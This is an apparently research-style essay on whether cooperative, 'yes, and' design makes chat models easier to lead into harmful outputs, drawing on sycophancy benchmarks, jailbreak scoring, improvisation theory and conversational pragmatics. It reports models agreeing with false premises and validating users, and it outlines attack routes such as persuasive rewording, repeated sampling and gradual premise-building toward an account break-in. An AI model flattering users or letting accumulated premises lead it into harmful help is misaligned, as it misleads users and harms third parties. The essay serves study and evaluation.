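# Does cooperative conversational design make AI models easier to lead into harmful outputs?

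## What the question means and how it is measured

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model (a program trained to predict text) that a developer has trained further to hold a conversation and help with tasks. Developers want these models to be friendly, willing and quick to build on what the user says. They also want them to correct mistakes and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. Researchers have worried for several years that these aims conflict, and the concern became more widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

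The question is whether designing a model to be cooperative makes it easier to lead into harmful outputs, but both terms are ambiguous. "Cooperative" can describe a model's tone, its treatment of the user's assumptions, or simple obedience. "Harmful outputs" can mean a reassuring reply to someone with a dangerous false belief, or working instructions for a crime.

### Three things "cooperative" can mean

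Suppose a frustrated team leader tells a chat model, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and asks for a draft complaint. A model with a warm tone acknowledges the frustration. A model that accepts the team leader's premises writes as though the delay was deliberate. An obedient model writes whatever complaint the team leader orders, even one that demands dismissal. None of these traits implies the others. For example, a model can sympathize with the frustration while maintaining that nobody has shown intent, and a curt model can still write the demand for dismissal.

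Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built the *FIGS* test partly because some earlier tests counted ordinary sympathy as a failure. It gives a model one score for yielding to the user and another for acknowledging the user's feelings. The experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its assistants had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to participants' views. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a false claim from praise of the person who made it.

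Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The experts broadly accepted that siding with a user's position counts, but rated a deferential tone or softened criticism close to neutral. This confusion affects how models are ranked. SycEval, which tests whether models abandon factual answers when a user objects, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which tests social validation in advice, ranks Gemini as the least.

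Some experiments specify cooperativeness as a personality trait instead. They use the Big Five, psychology's standard model of personality, which scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness covers trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that it predicts sycophancy. Its effect on harmful compliance is much harder to predict. Agreeable people dislike conflict and tend to go along with what others ask, which would favour compliance, but they also care about other people, including whoever the request would hurt. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, use HEXACO, a related model with six scales, to describe three kinds of agreement, which are motivated by warmth, a wish for approval and a wish to avoid conflict. Each kind has its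 own mix of traits, and the only one common to all three is flexibility, the part of agreeableness that concerns compromise. An instruction to "be agreeable" therefore probably changes several things at once.

### How a chat model gets its manner

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, which gives it knowledge and the ability to write in many styles, but no consistent way of responding. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations, and it picks up their tone and habits.

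Learning from human preferences usually comes next. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which crowd-workers compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model towards responses that the preference model scores highly. Finally, whoever deploys the model can write a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's first message, and use it to request a warm companion or a terse technician without retraining the model.

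Models learn to refuse through the same process, though not always from the same data. Anthropic trained the preference model for Claude 2 (2023) on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. This is one reason not to assume that a model that has learned to please has also become less likely to refuse.

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied which features of a response predict that people will prefer it. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a regression to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also tended to favour truthful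 responses.

Claude 2's preference model was also tested on choices between a correction of a user's misconception and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. The model favoured agreement over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still picked agreement 45% of the time. These results come from 2023 models and are mixed. Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, and some sycophancy was present before it began.

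More recent work finds a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three preference datasets with a grader that takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes from users of a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Much of that gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what instructions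 they receive.

Other experiments have found that training a model directly for warmth can also raise sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when a model judge with a written rubric replaces the human rater. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, with no mention of sycophancy, and some of the rubrics rewarded replies that validate the user's views. Small Llama models, each trained on one of 20 such rubrics, agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The team chose those 20 values because they were likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

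Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question had the largest effect in the study, and it required no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Four outcomes and their scores

A model can do well on one of the following outcomes and badly on another, so they need separate scores.

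| Outcome | What researchers do | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | Ask the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion | Rise in error rate |
| Complying with a plain harmful request | Send the request in ordinary words | Refusal rate |
| Complying under social pressure | Add flattery, distress, claimed authority or persuasion to the same request | Attack success rate, beside the rate for the plain request |
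| Giving way over many turns | Keep pushing through a conversation | Turn of first failure, or share of conversations with any failure |

False agreement should be measured as a model's error rate when the user states a mistaken belief minus its error rate when the user states none. The subtraction is needed because a model may answer wrongly from ignorance rather than sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a tentative wrong suggestion to factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27%. They also recorded whether models dropped correct answers when a user questioned them, gave kinder feedback on work the user claimed to like, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

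Personal dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) uses verdicts from an online forum whose readers judge whether the person telling a story behaved badly. A reply counts as sycophantic if the model sides with a writer the forum found at fault. Treating a crowd's verdict as the truth is workable but debatable.

For plain harmful requests, the refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Not all the other responses are harmful compliance, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful.

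Attack success rate is a simple fraction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as

attack success rate = (rule-breaking responses under attack) ÷ (responses evaluated under attack)

and pairs it with the rate for the unmodified requests, because a model may already give harmful answers without any attack. An "attack" need not involve social pressure. Many are technical tricks, such as translating the request into a rare language, and a high overall rate may say nothing about whether a friendly or insistent user can talk the model round. What bears on cooperative design is the gap between a plain request and the same request with social pressure added.

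Conversations need a measure of time. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) runs 500 five-turn dialogues and records the "Turn of Flip", when the model first gives way, and the "Number of Flip", how often it changes its stance. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) borrows survival analysis from medicine. If T is the round of the first failure, the hazard h(t) is the probability of failing at round t given no failure before it, and the probability of getting past round t without a failure is

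S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The distinction matters for testing whether a user can lead a model into harmful outputs step by step. If the hazard is constant, longer conversations fail more often just because they offer more chances to fail. Only a rising hazard suggests that the model becomes easier to lead as the conversation continues.

Published figures do not always separate a risk that rises during a conversation from repeated chances to fail. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, reports that among seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.58% first did so after the opening turn. A small, constant risk on every turn would give about 86%, so this figure does not show that risk rises. *TAF-MED* (2026), which covers users who say they plan to treat themselves medically, offers better evidence of a rise. Unsafe replies made up 26.4% of first replies,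 and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one. Three independent chances at 26.4% would produce about 60%, but the rate for second replies was 63.0%, which repeated chances at a constant rate cannot explain.

Not every change of position is a failure. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure when a model changes its position because the user insists, but also when it keeps its position after the user produces good evidence. Their conversations run to five messages from each side.

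### Weaknesses in the scoring

The simplest way to score refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count every reply without one as a success for the attacker. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that this method can greatly overstate success. When they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge that checked whether each reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching looks especially risky for studies of warmth, because a gentle refusal may contain none of the listed phrases.

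Model judges do better, but their accuracy varies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, matched the human label in 92.3% and 95.2% of cases. On the dataset that excluded open refusals, human labels confirmed only 64.7% of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as successes.

Such errors do not cancel out when researchers compare two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

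measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of harmful compliance, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems comply equally often (50%) and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on each. A warm model and a neutral one write differently, so a careful study would check its judge on each of them separately.

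The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% for p = 1% and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with only one.

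The number of attempts also complicates the comparison most relevant to social pressure. Nguyen and colleagues, using a model as judge, found that persuasive rewording raised the success rate from 0% to 22% on Llama 2, from 24% to 100% on Vicuna and from 0% to 36% on Qwen3. But the persuasive condition took the best result from five versions of each request. In a separate run, sending Llama 2 each unchanged request 100 times raised its rate to 50%.

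Their test had only 50 requests, so a single request moves a rate by two points, and zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The zeros for Llama 2 and Qwen3 also show a ceiling effect. A model that already refuses every plain request cannot become measurably more careful, and a slight loosening might show up only on less blatant requests. Some test sets have the opposite fault and include requests that a model can helpfully answer without causing harm. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one collection of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

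The results of tests for false agreement depend on how the tests are worded. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, which had reported that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. Among the weaker objections, only the early version named a specific alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five experiments. Moving an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question also changed how often models gave way, raising the rate by 19.0 points in one small model and lowering it by 7.8 in another on the same 36 questions.

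## What improvisation theory says about accepting a partner's ideas

Improvisers perform without a script, so a scene contains only what the players put into it. Much of their training is learning to accept whatever a partner has just invented and build on it. Several writers have compared chat models to improvisers, and the comparison suggests that a cooperative model might accept a series of small steps and end up producing something it would have refused if asked directly.

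### Offers, blocks and "yes, and"

Much of the vocabulary for accepting or rejecting a partner's ideas comes from *Impro* (1981; first published 1979) by Keith Johnstone, who began teaching actors at the Royal Court Theatre Studio in 1963. Johnstone calls anything an actor does an "offer", which a partner can accept or block. A block is anything that stops the action from developing or "wipes out your partner's premise". If one player asks whether the other's name is Smith and the answer is no, the questioner can't use the idea he had for the scene. If the answer is yes, he can accuse Smith of having an affair with the questioner's wife, and the scene can continue.

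Accepting a partner's ideas makes a scene work because neither player has to invent a whole story. In one class that Johnstone describes, an actor playing a doctor said he would have to amputate a patient's leg. The patient replied that the doctor had amputated that leg last time. This took the amputation for granted and gave the doctor a new problem, a pain in a wooden leg. The doctor diagnosed woodworm, the patient's chair collapsed, and the doctor cried that the woodworm had reached the furniture. Nobody had planned this, but each line built on the previous one and limited what could sensibly follow, so the scene became more definite as it went on.

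Johnstone believed that players block mainly out of fear. They resist a partner's ideas while they search for a better one of their own, then try to make the partner follow it. He saw something similar in a game where players mimed giving each other presents. Those who tried to give interesting presents felt they were competing, while those who tried to make the most of what they received grew warmer towards each other.

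"Yes, and" is the popular summary of these ideas. Dan Goldstein (1996), in a list of rules of thumb for improvisers, explains it as accepting a piece of information as fact and then adding a little more. Johnstone mentions it only in a parenthesis, as the companion to a game called "Yes, but", which he credits to the American teacher Viola Spolin. Spolin's *Improvisation for the Theater* (1968) lists well over a hundred exercises, but none is called "Yes, and" or "Yes, but". She emphasizes agreement within the group. She treats a scene as a game whose rules the players must agree on before they can play, and within those rules they may do as they like. Her student Gary Schwartz, in *The Difference between Spolin Games and Popular Improv*, credits "yes, and" to Del Close, another of her students. Schwartz regards it as a simplification of what Spolin called "following the follower", in which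 players attend to each other so closely that they move in unison. A user giving instructions to an assistant is in a very different situation, because only the assistant is following.

Johnstone also connects accepting with status, by which he means something a person does through posture, eye contact or choice of words. A tramp can therefore play high status, and a duchess can play low status. Low-status players tend to accept offers, and high-status players tend to block any action they cannot control. This is the closest the theory comes to linking a deferential manner with a willingness to go along. But Johnstone treats the link as a habit that players can unlearn, and he sees no reason why someone playing high status cannot accept a partner's ideas.

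### Accepting a situation while declining a request

Johnstone's examples distinguish accepting a premise from obeying an order. In one, an employer tells a servant to leave because he is incompetent, and the servant answers "No, Sir!" This is not a block, because the actor has accepted that he is a servant and that his employer is angry. In another, a player cries "Unhand me, Sir Jasper", and her partner lets her go and tells her to do what she likes. He has done as she asked, but Johnstone thinks this is probably a block, because it destroys the villain character she offered him.

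Suppose a panicking student tells a chat model that they overslept and missed an essay deadline, and asks for an email telling their tutor that their grandmother has died. A blocking reply would question whether there was a deadline, or change the subject. A reply that accepted everything would write the email and, following "yes, and", add a funeral on Thursday and a long train journey. A model could also accept the situation but decline the request, by acknowledging the missed deadline and the panic, saying that it will not invent a death, and drafting an honest email asking for two more days.

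The choice matters more on the next turn. Suppose the tutor replies kindly and asks for confirmation, and the student now wants a letter from the funeral director. If the model wrote the false email, the letter fits a story it has already helped build, including the day of the funeral, whereas the honest email contains no funeral for a letter to confirm.

Johnstone's own practice suggests that good improvisation does not always leave room for a refusal like this. One of his students, playing a man with his trousers on back to front, said "No!" when his partner offered to take them off. Another backed out of a scene about gelding an elephant. Both refused because they were embarrassed, and Johnstone counts both refusals as blocks because the action stopped. He told improvisers not to feel responsible for the material that emerged, and decided that teachers should ignore the content of scenes.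 This made sense in the theatre, because audiences pay to see the things that people avoid in life, but it would be reckless as a rule for an assistant that handles real requests.

### Language models as improvisers

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They start from next-word prediction, written as the probability of each possible word (strictly, a word or part of one) given all the words before it:

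P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ).

The system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A system prompt at the top of the text might describe a polite and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages and the model's replies are added to the same text, and as the conversation grows, they can extend or overwrite the opening description. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a user can coax the model, deliberately or not, into playing a role that its designers never intended.

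"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser rather than a scripted actor, because it does not settle on one character in advance. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions. The user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, and the model says it has, although the text records no object. In answer to the user's questions, the model says the object is not alive, is not bigger than a shoe, and is made of metal. Each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each reduces the number of objects that would fit. When the user gives up, the model might name a key. If the user regenerates that reply, the model might name a coin instead, since a coin fits the answers equally well. A person who had chosen a key at the start could not honestly switch to a coin.

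Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's character works like the hidden object. Many characters are compatible with the opening lines, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. One way to write this is

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | character, conversation) × P(character | conversation),

where the sum runs over all the characters that the model could play. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to these characters, so the formula is best read as a description of behaviour.

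Their argument is also dated in two respects. First, it concerns base models, which have had only pretraining, whereas developers now train chat models heavily towards one particular character. Second, as they concede in a footnote, a model could easily play twenty questions properly by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write hidden reasoning before they reply, so they can commit to an object, provided that reasoning is still in the text they receive on later turns.

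In *"Yes, and" mode*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford recasts this account of role play as improvisation. In his version, a model always produces the sort of thing someone would say next, constrained only by consistency with what came before. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is overwhelmingly likely. If the user asks whether the model loves them, many answers are plausible, and the one that appears depends much more on the conversation so far. Stafford infers that a chatbot gives people something that sounds like an answer. This is a fair warning about questions without checkable answers, but it is too sweeping for models that developers also train on problems with checkable solutions.

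The comparison is incomplete, however, because the twenty-questions example doesn't explain why a model would accept a user's ideas. A model can stay consistent with a conversation without agreeing with the other person in it. If the text so far is a bitter argument, the most plausible next line is another objection, and a model that continued it faithfully would keep blocking. The tendency to accept ideas must come from the friendly, helpful character that developers choose and from training on human preferences.

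### What the comparison predicts about being led

Taken together, the two parts give a fairly precise prediction. Each time a model accepts a premise and adds to it, the text contains more evidence of a character who goes along with this user, and a refusal becomes a less likely continuation. The hazard of a first failure should therefore rise with the number of steps the model has accepted. Several more specific results should follow:

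- A harmful request should succeed more often at the end of a gradual conversation than on its own, or after an equally long conversation about something unrelated.
- If an experimenter keeps the user's messages but replaces the model's earlier acceptances with polite refusals, compliance with the final request should fall.
- Putting the final request in a new conversation should remove the effect.
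- Warm wording should make little difference unless the model also accepts what the user has proposed.

If the hazard rose just as fast in conversations where the model had accepted nothing, conversation length alone would better explain the rise. A flat average hazard would be harder to interpret, because the conversations that are easiest to corrupt fail first and drop out. This lowers the average on later turns and could hide a rise within each remaining conversation.

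Johnstone's book shows what being led looks like through an exercise by the director Bill Gaskill, who made one actor responsible for everything in a scene while the partner only assisted. In one example, the partner hands over a parcel, unwraps it, helps the other actor into a suit and fetches a helmet. He then discovers that he is working the air pump for a diver about to go down to a wreck. Johnstone found the exercise most elegant when the audience could not tell that one actor was controlling the other.

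The other example comes from his own troupe, which recorded one side of a dialogue and played it to an actor who had never heard it. The voice belongs to an ant that wants to surrender. It asks the actor to pick it up, then to hold it close to his eye, then to put its friend Willy on his shoulder. Willy climbs into the actor's ear and bursts a paper bag against the eardrum, and the ant starts giving orders. The early requests are trivial and give no sign of how the scene will end. The actor had to accept them all or fail, because the tape could not adapt to his responses, but a chat model can decline at any point without ending the conversation.

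### "Yes, and" in dialogue systems and on stage

Researchers have tried to teach the habit to machines directly. In *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues*, Cho and May (2020) wanted to stop chatbots of the time from repeating themselves or answering "I don't know". They paid crowd-workers to transcribe "yes, and" exchanges from *Spontaneanation*, an improv podcast, which yielded 10,959 exchanges, about a quarter of all the podcast's turns. They then trained a classifier to find likely examples in film scripts, had people check the results, and retrained it over four rounds. The resulting collection, SPOLIN, contains 26,435 pairs of lines.

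Cho and May sorted a sample of 200 of these pairs and found an explicit sign of assent, such as "yeah" or "sure", in only 15%. In 78% the acceptance was implied, and the remaining 7% were "yes-buts", which keep the shared reality but turn down a suggestion. In one of these, a character says that everyone must recite the chant for the king, and the other begs them not to because it is too erotic. The reply refuses the request but still accepts that the king and the chant exist. Some replies that contained words of assent did not qualify, because they added nothing relevant. Sardines Magazine, a theatre magazine, similarly criticises improvisers who say "yes" dutifully without engaging with the offer.

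Cho and May used the collection, SPOLIN, to fine-tune a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Human evaluators then ranked four replies to each of 100 prompts, from 1 for the best "yes, and" to 4 for the worst. A model trained only on Persona-chat, a set of casual conversations, had an average rank of 3.67. Further training on SPOLIN modestly improved this to 3.17, while the original human replies averaged 1.92. When the model was first trained on DailyDialog instead, adding SPOLIN barely improved the average, from 3.37 to 3.31.

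Cho and May's study provides no evidence about harmful compliance, because they sent the models no harmful requests and the version of GPT-2 they used had no refusal training that "yes, and" could have weakened. A better test would train one copy of a current chat model on "yes, and" exchanges and another on a matched set of ordinary dialogue, then compare how often each refuses harmful requests. The theatre experiments that followed did not do this either, though studies that fine-tune models for warmth or role play come closer.

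Theatre experiments show how well language models fit into a scene. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (Branch, Mirowski and Mathewson, 2021), GPT-3 narrated while professional improvisers acted. During one 12-minute scene, the model generated 455 sentences, and a human operator chose which to read out. One performer was playing a sad character when the character was described in the narration as happy, and the performer enjoyed having to make sense of it. Improvisers call this "justification", which means fitting a surprising statement into what the scene has already established. All five performers were satisfied with how the model moved the story forward, though three slightly agreed that it mainly introduced absurd or random information.

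A larger trial had more mixed results. In *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre*, Branch, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in 26 shows at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe. A human curator picked from a constant stream of generated lines, and either a small robot or an actor with an earpiece delivered them. In 21 survey responses from performers, one wrote of the AI character, "He makes it difficult to yes and", and another listed a lack of full collaboration as the biggest challenge. A third found that its lines often elevated the scene. By default, the models tended to supply helpful information, so the team added buttons that asked for "more snarky" or "more punny" replies.

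It is hard to know how much of this was due to the models, which are now several generations old. Speech recognition also made errors, lines arrived late, and the curator had to read and listen at the same time. Still, the trial is evidence against equating a helpful assistant with a good improviser. In both productions, the people on stage did much of the accepting by finding reasons for whatever lines the machine produced.

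### The limits that improvisers keep

Fratelli Bologna's *The Contract the Article Missed* (2026), an essay by an improvisation trainer who draws on Johnstone, describes the shared reality of a scene as a contract that either player can revoke at any moment. On this view, accepting one of a partner's inventions never commits a player to accepting the next. Likewise, a model that had already written the student's false email could still refuse to write the funeral director's letter. The essay is one trainer's account, though, and it does not explain how to stop a scene.

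The trainer also expects actors to work inconvenient facts into the scene. During one performance, an audience member dropped something on the wooden floor. One actor asked whether the other had heard it, and the other replied that they were not alone in the house.

In the 2021 show with GPT-3 as narrator, Branch and colleagues used automated filters to remove offensive sentences, and the operator could leave out or reword what remained. This screening took place outside the scene, so the actors could accept the narration more freely.

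## What research on human conversation says about going along with others

People in ordinary conversation accept each other's ideas much as improvisers do, but without needing to be trained. They take unfamiliar facts on trust, let small errors pass and reuse each other's words. Philosophers and linguists have several explanations for these habits, which together suggest that a user could lead a chat model by getting it to accept premises that make a later request look reasonable.

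### Cooperating is not the same as agreeing

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people can mean more than they literally say because listeners assume that speakers are cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?" The hearer usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes" because they work out that the question is a request.

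Grice's cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this into four groups of rules, or maxims: speakers should give enough information but not too much, be truthful, be relevant, and be clear. Being truthful means not saying what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The motorist will assume that the garage is open, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant.

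Suppose the motorist says that the garage round the corner is open all night, and the passer-by knows that it closed last year. Agreeing would be pleasant, but it would break the rule about truthfulness and leave the motorist without petrol, so the cooperative reply is to contradict the motorist. On Grice's account, then, sycophancy is a failure to cooperate, and a model trained to accept whatever users take for granted would often be a poor conversation partner.

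Grice also allowed speakers to opt out openly, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed. A model that declines a harmful request does something similar, without misleading anyone. But none of the four groups of maxims requires a speaker to decline, and accurate, relevant and clear instructions for a burglary would satisfy all of them. Requiring truthfulness therefore rules out false agreement but not harmful compliance.

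### How a premise becomes accepted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "My sister is meeting me at the airport" presupposes that the speaker has a sister. A listener who has never heard of her will probably not ask whether she exists.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), explained why such remarks rarely cause trouble. If a remark needs a presupposition that is missing, the presupposition "springs into existence" and makes the remark acceptable. Philosophers call this accommodation. Lewis added that it happens only within limits, and only if the other people go along with it, which they can do by staying silent.

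Lewis compared the state of a conversation to the score in a baseball game. Sider explains in *Lewis on Scorekeeping* that this score covers the whole state of play, including what the speakers currently presuppose, and determines which moves are acceptable. Unlike a baseball score, the conversational score often changes to allow a move that would otherwise be unacceptable. A batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

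Plausibility is one limit on this process. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that a listener will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. Authority can also limit it. Lewis applied his idea to permission too, arguing that when someone in charge says an action is allowed, what is allowed changes to make the statement true. A user who tells a model that it may ignore its usual rules is trying to do the same, generally without being in charge.

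Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher, described the result as common ground, the information that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes and recognizes that the others accept. People can accept something in this sense without believing it. Two friends planning a picnic can accept that it will be sunny just so they can choose the food. *Scorekeeping* (2018), a philosophy paper that builds on Lewis, treats an assertion as both a proposal to add information to the common ground and a commitment by the speaker. Someone who only asks whether it will be sunny makes no such proposal.

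The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground, a process he called grounding. For example, a customer might ask a new barista for "the usual", and the barista asks which drink that is. People also say "I see", repeat a detail or ask a follow-up question to show that they have understood, which is different from agreeing. A listener can establish that a friend thinks his boss is a crook without accepting that the boss is one.

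### Why contradiction costs something

People correct each other much less often than they would if they only wanted to exchange accurate information. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained this reluctance in a theory of politeness that builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the public self-image that people try to maintain. They divided face into a wish for approval (positive face) and a wish to act without interference (negative face). Contradicting people threatens their positive face, and giving them orders threatens their negative face.

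Their estimate of how serious a threat is has three parts:

seriousness = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + how serious the act is in that culture.

This would explain why an employee might correct a friend bluntly, hedge the same correction to a colleague and say nothing to a senior manager. The formula organizes the factors, but they can't be added up because they have no agreed unit.

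*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who wrongly believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. Correcting Peter could embarrass him, but if Mary answers "65", he will conclude that she believes in the king too.

A chat model doesn't have a manager it might offend, but it learns from text written by people who do, and from raters who may dislike being contradicted. The ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy draws on the same theory, according to *PARROT* (2025), a paper about another sycophancy test. One of ELEPHANT's four measures, "framing", resembles Lewis's accommodation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines framing as accepting a user's characterization of a situation instead of challenging it.

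### Matching a partner's style

The word "accommodation" has a second meaning in communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s. The theory is about how people adjust the way they speak to a partner. Suppose a Scottish lawyer takes a call from an English client. If she softens her accent, she is converging. If she speaks as she always does, Giles would call it maintenance. If the client mocks her accent and she makes it broader, she is diverging.

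Convergence can also produce a shared vocabulary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a 1987 experiment in which pairs of people playing a maze game settled on a common way to describe locations. This helped them play, and they had to agree only on the words. The lawyer can likewise soften her accent while telling her client that the case is hopeless. A model that copies a user's phrasing may therefore be no more likely to accept the user's claims.

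### From accepted premises to a harmful request

Suppose a user tells a chat model that their brother is stealing from their elderly mother. The model sympathizes and asks no questions. The next message mentions "the savings he emptied last month", which assumes a particular theft took place, and the model suggests calling the bank. The user then asks how to get into the brother's email account to find proof. The earlier messages make this look like an attempt to protect a victim, but in a new conversation it would be a plain request to break into someone's account.

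Stalnaker's account gives a simple way to write this down. Let C₀ be the set of possible situations that the conversation has left open at the start, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the situations in which each premise is true. After the model has let n premises pass, the situations still open are

Cₙ = C₀ ∩ p₁ ∩ p₂ ∩ … ∩ pₙ,

where ∩ means keeping only the situations that the sets have in common. Each unchallenged premise removes some possibilities. In the example, the situations in which the brother is innocent have disappeared, although the user has offered no evidence. The model then interprets the request against those that remain.

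Interpreting requests this way is usually sensible. A nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a drug has a good reason to know, and a model that ignored everything a user had said would be useless. Context can also make a model more careful, for example if the user has said they want revenge on the brother. The model could also accept the user's account of the theft and still refuse to help with the break-in.

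The hypothesis therefore requires both that models let doubtful premises pass and that doing so makes them more willing to give harmful help. Experiments on conversation have tested the first claim in some detail.

### Questions with false premises

Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which falsely presupposed that a politician had taken part in a rival party's conference. In one, they asked whether a far-right party resented that its co-leader had held a language course at a centre-right conference. Across the set, they used 23 words or constructions that introduce presuppositions, such as "resent" and "after". Three models answered each question three times, and seven annotators judged whether each reply accepted the premise, rejected it or left the matter unclear.

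Lachenmaier and colleagues used less obvious falsehoods. They took the positions of four German parties from an official voting guide and wrote 882 loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that a party supported a policy it in fact opposed. They also asked the models directly about the same positions. Both experiments used the same three models, and the results differed widely.

| Model | Sieker and colleagues: accepted | Rejected | Lachenmaier and colleagues: accepted | Rejected |
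|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 84.1% | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.5% | 2.4% | 64.1% | 10.4% |

GPT-4o rejected far more of the conference stories than the false party positions, which fits the idea that plausibility limits accommodation. There was a similar pattern within the first experiment, where GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of premises about unlikely activities such as karaoke, but only 73.7% of those about ordinary activities such as speeches. Sieker and colleagues chose premises they expected people to reject, but did not test this with people in either experiment.

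Some of the failures occurred because the models lacked the relevant knowledge. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave the right answer about a party's position 76.5% of the time, and Llama did so only 51.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. But GPT-4o often failed to reject a user's false premise even when it answered direct questions about the same position correctly. For the positions on which it answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts in only 52.7% of cases.

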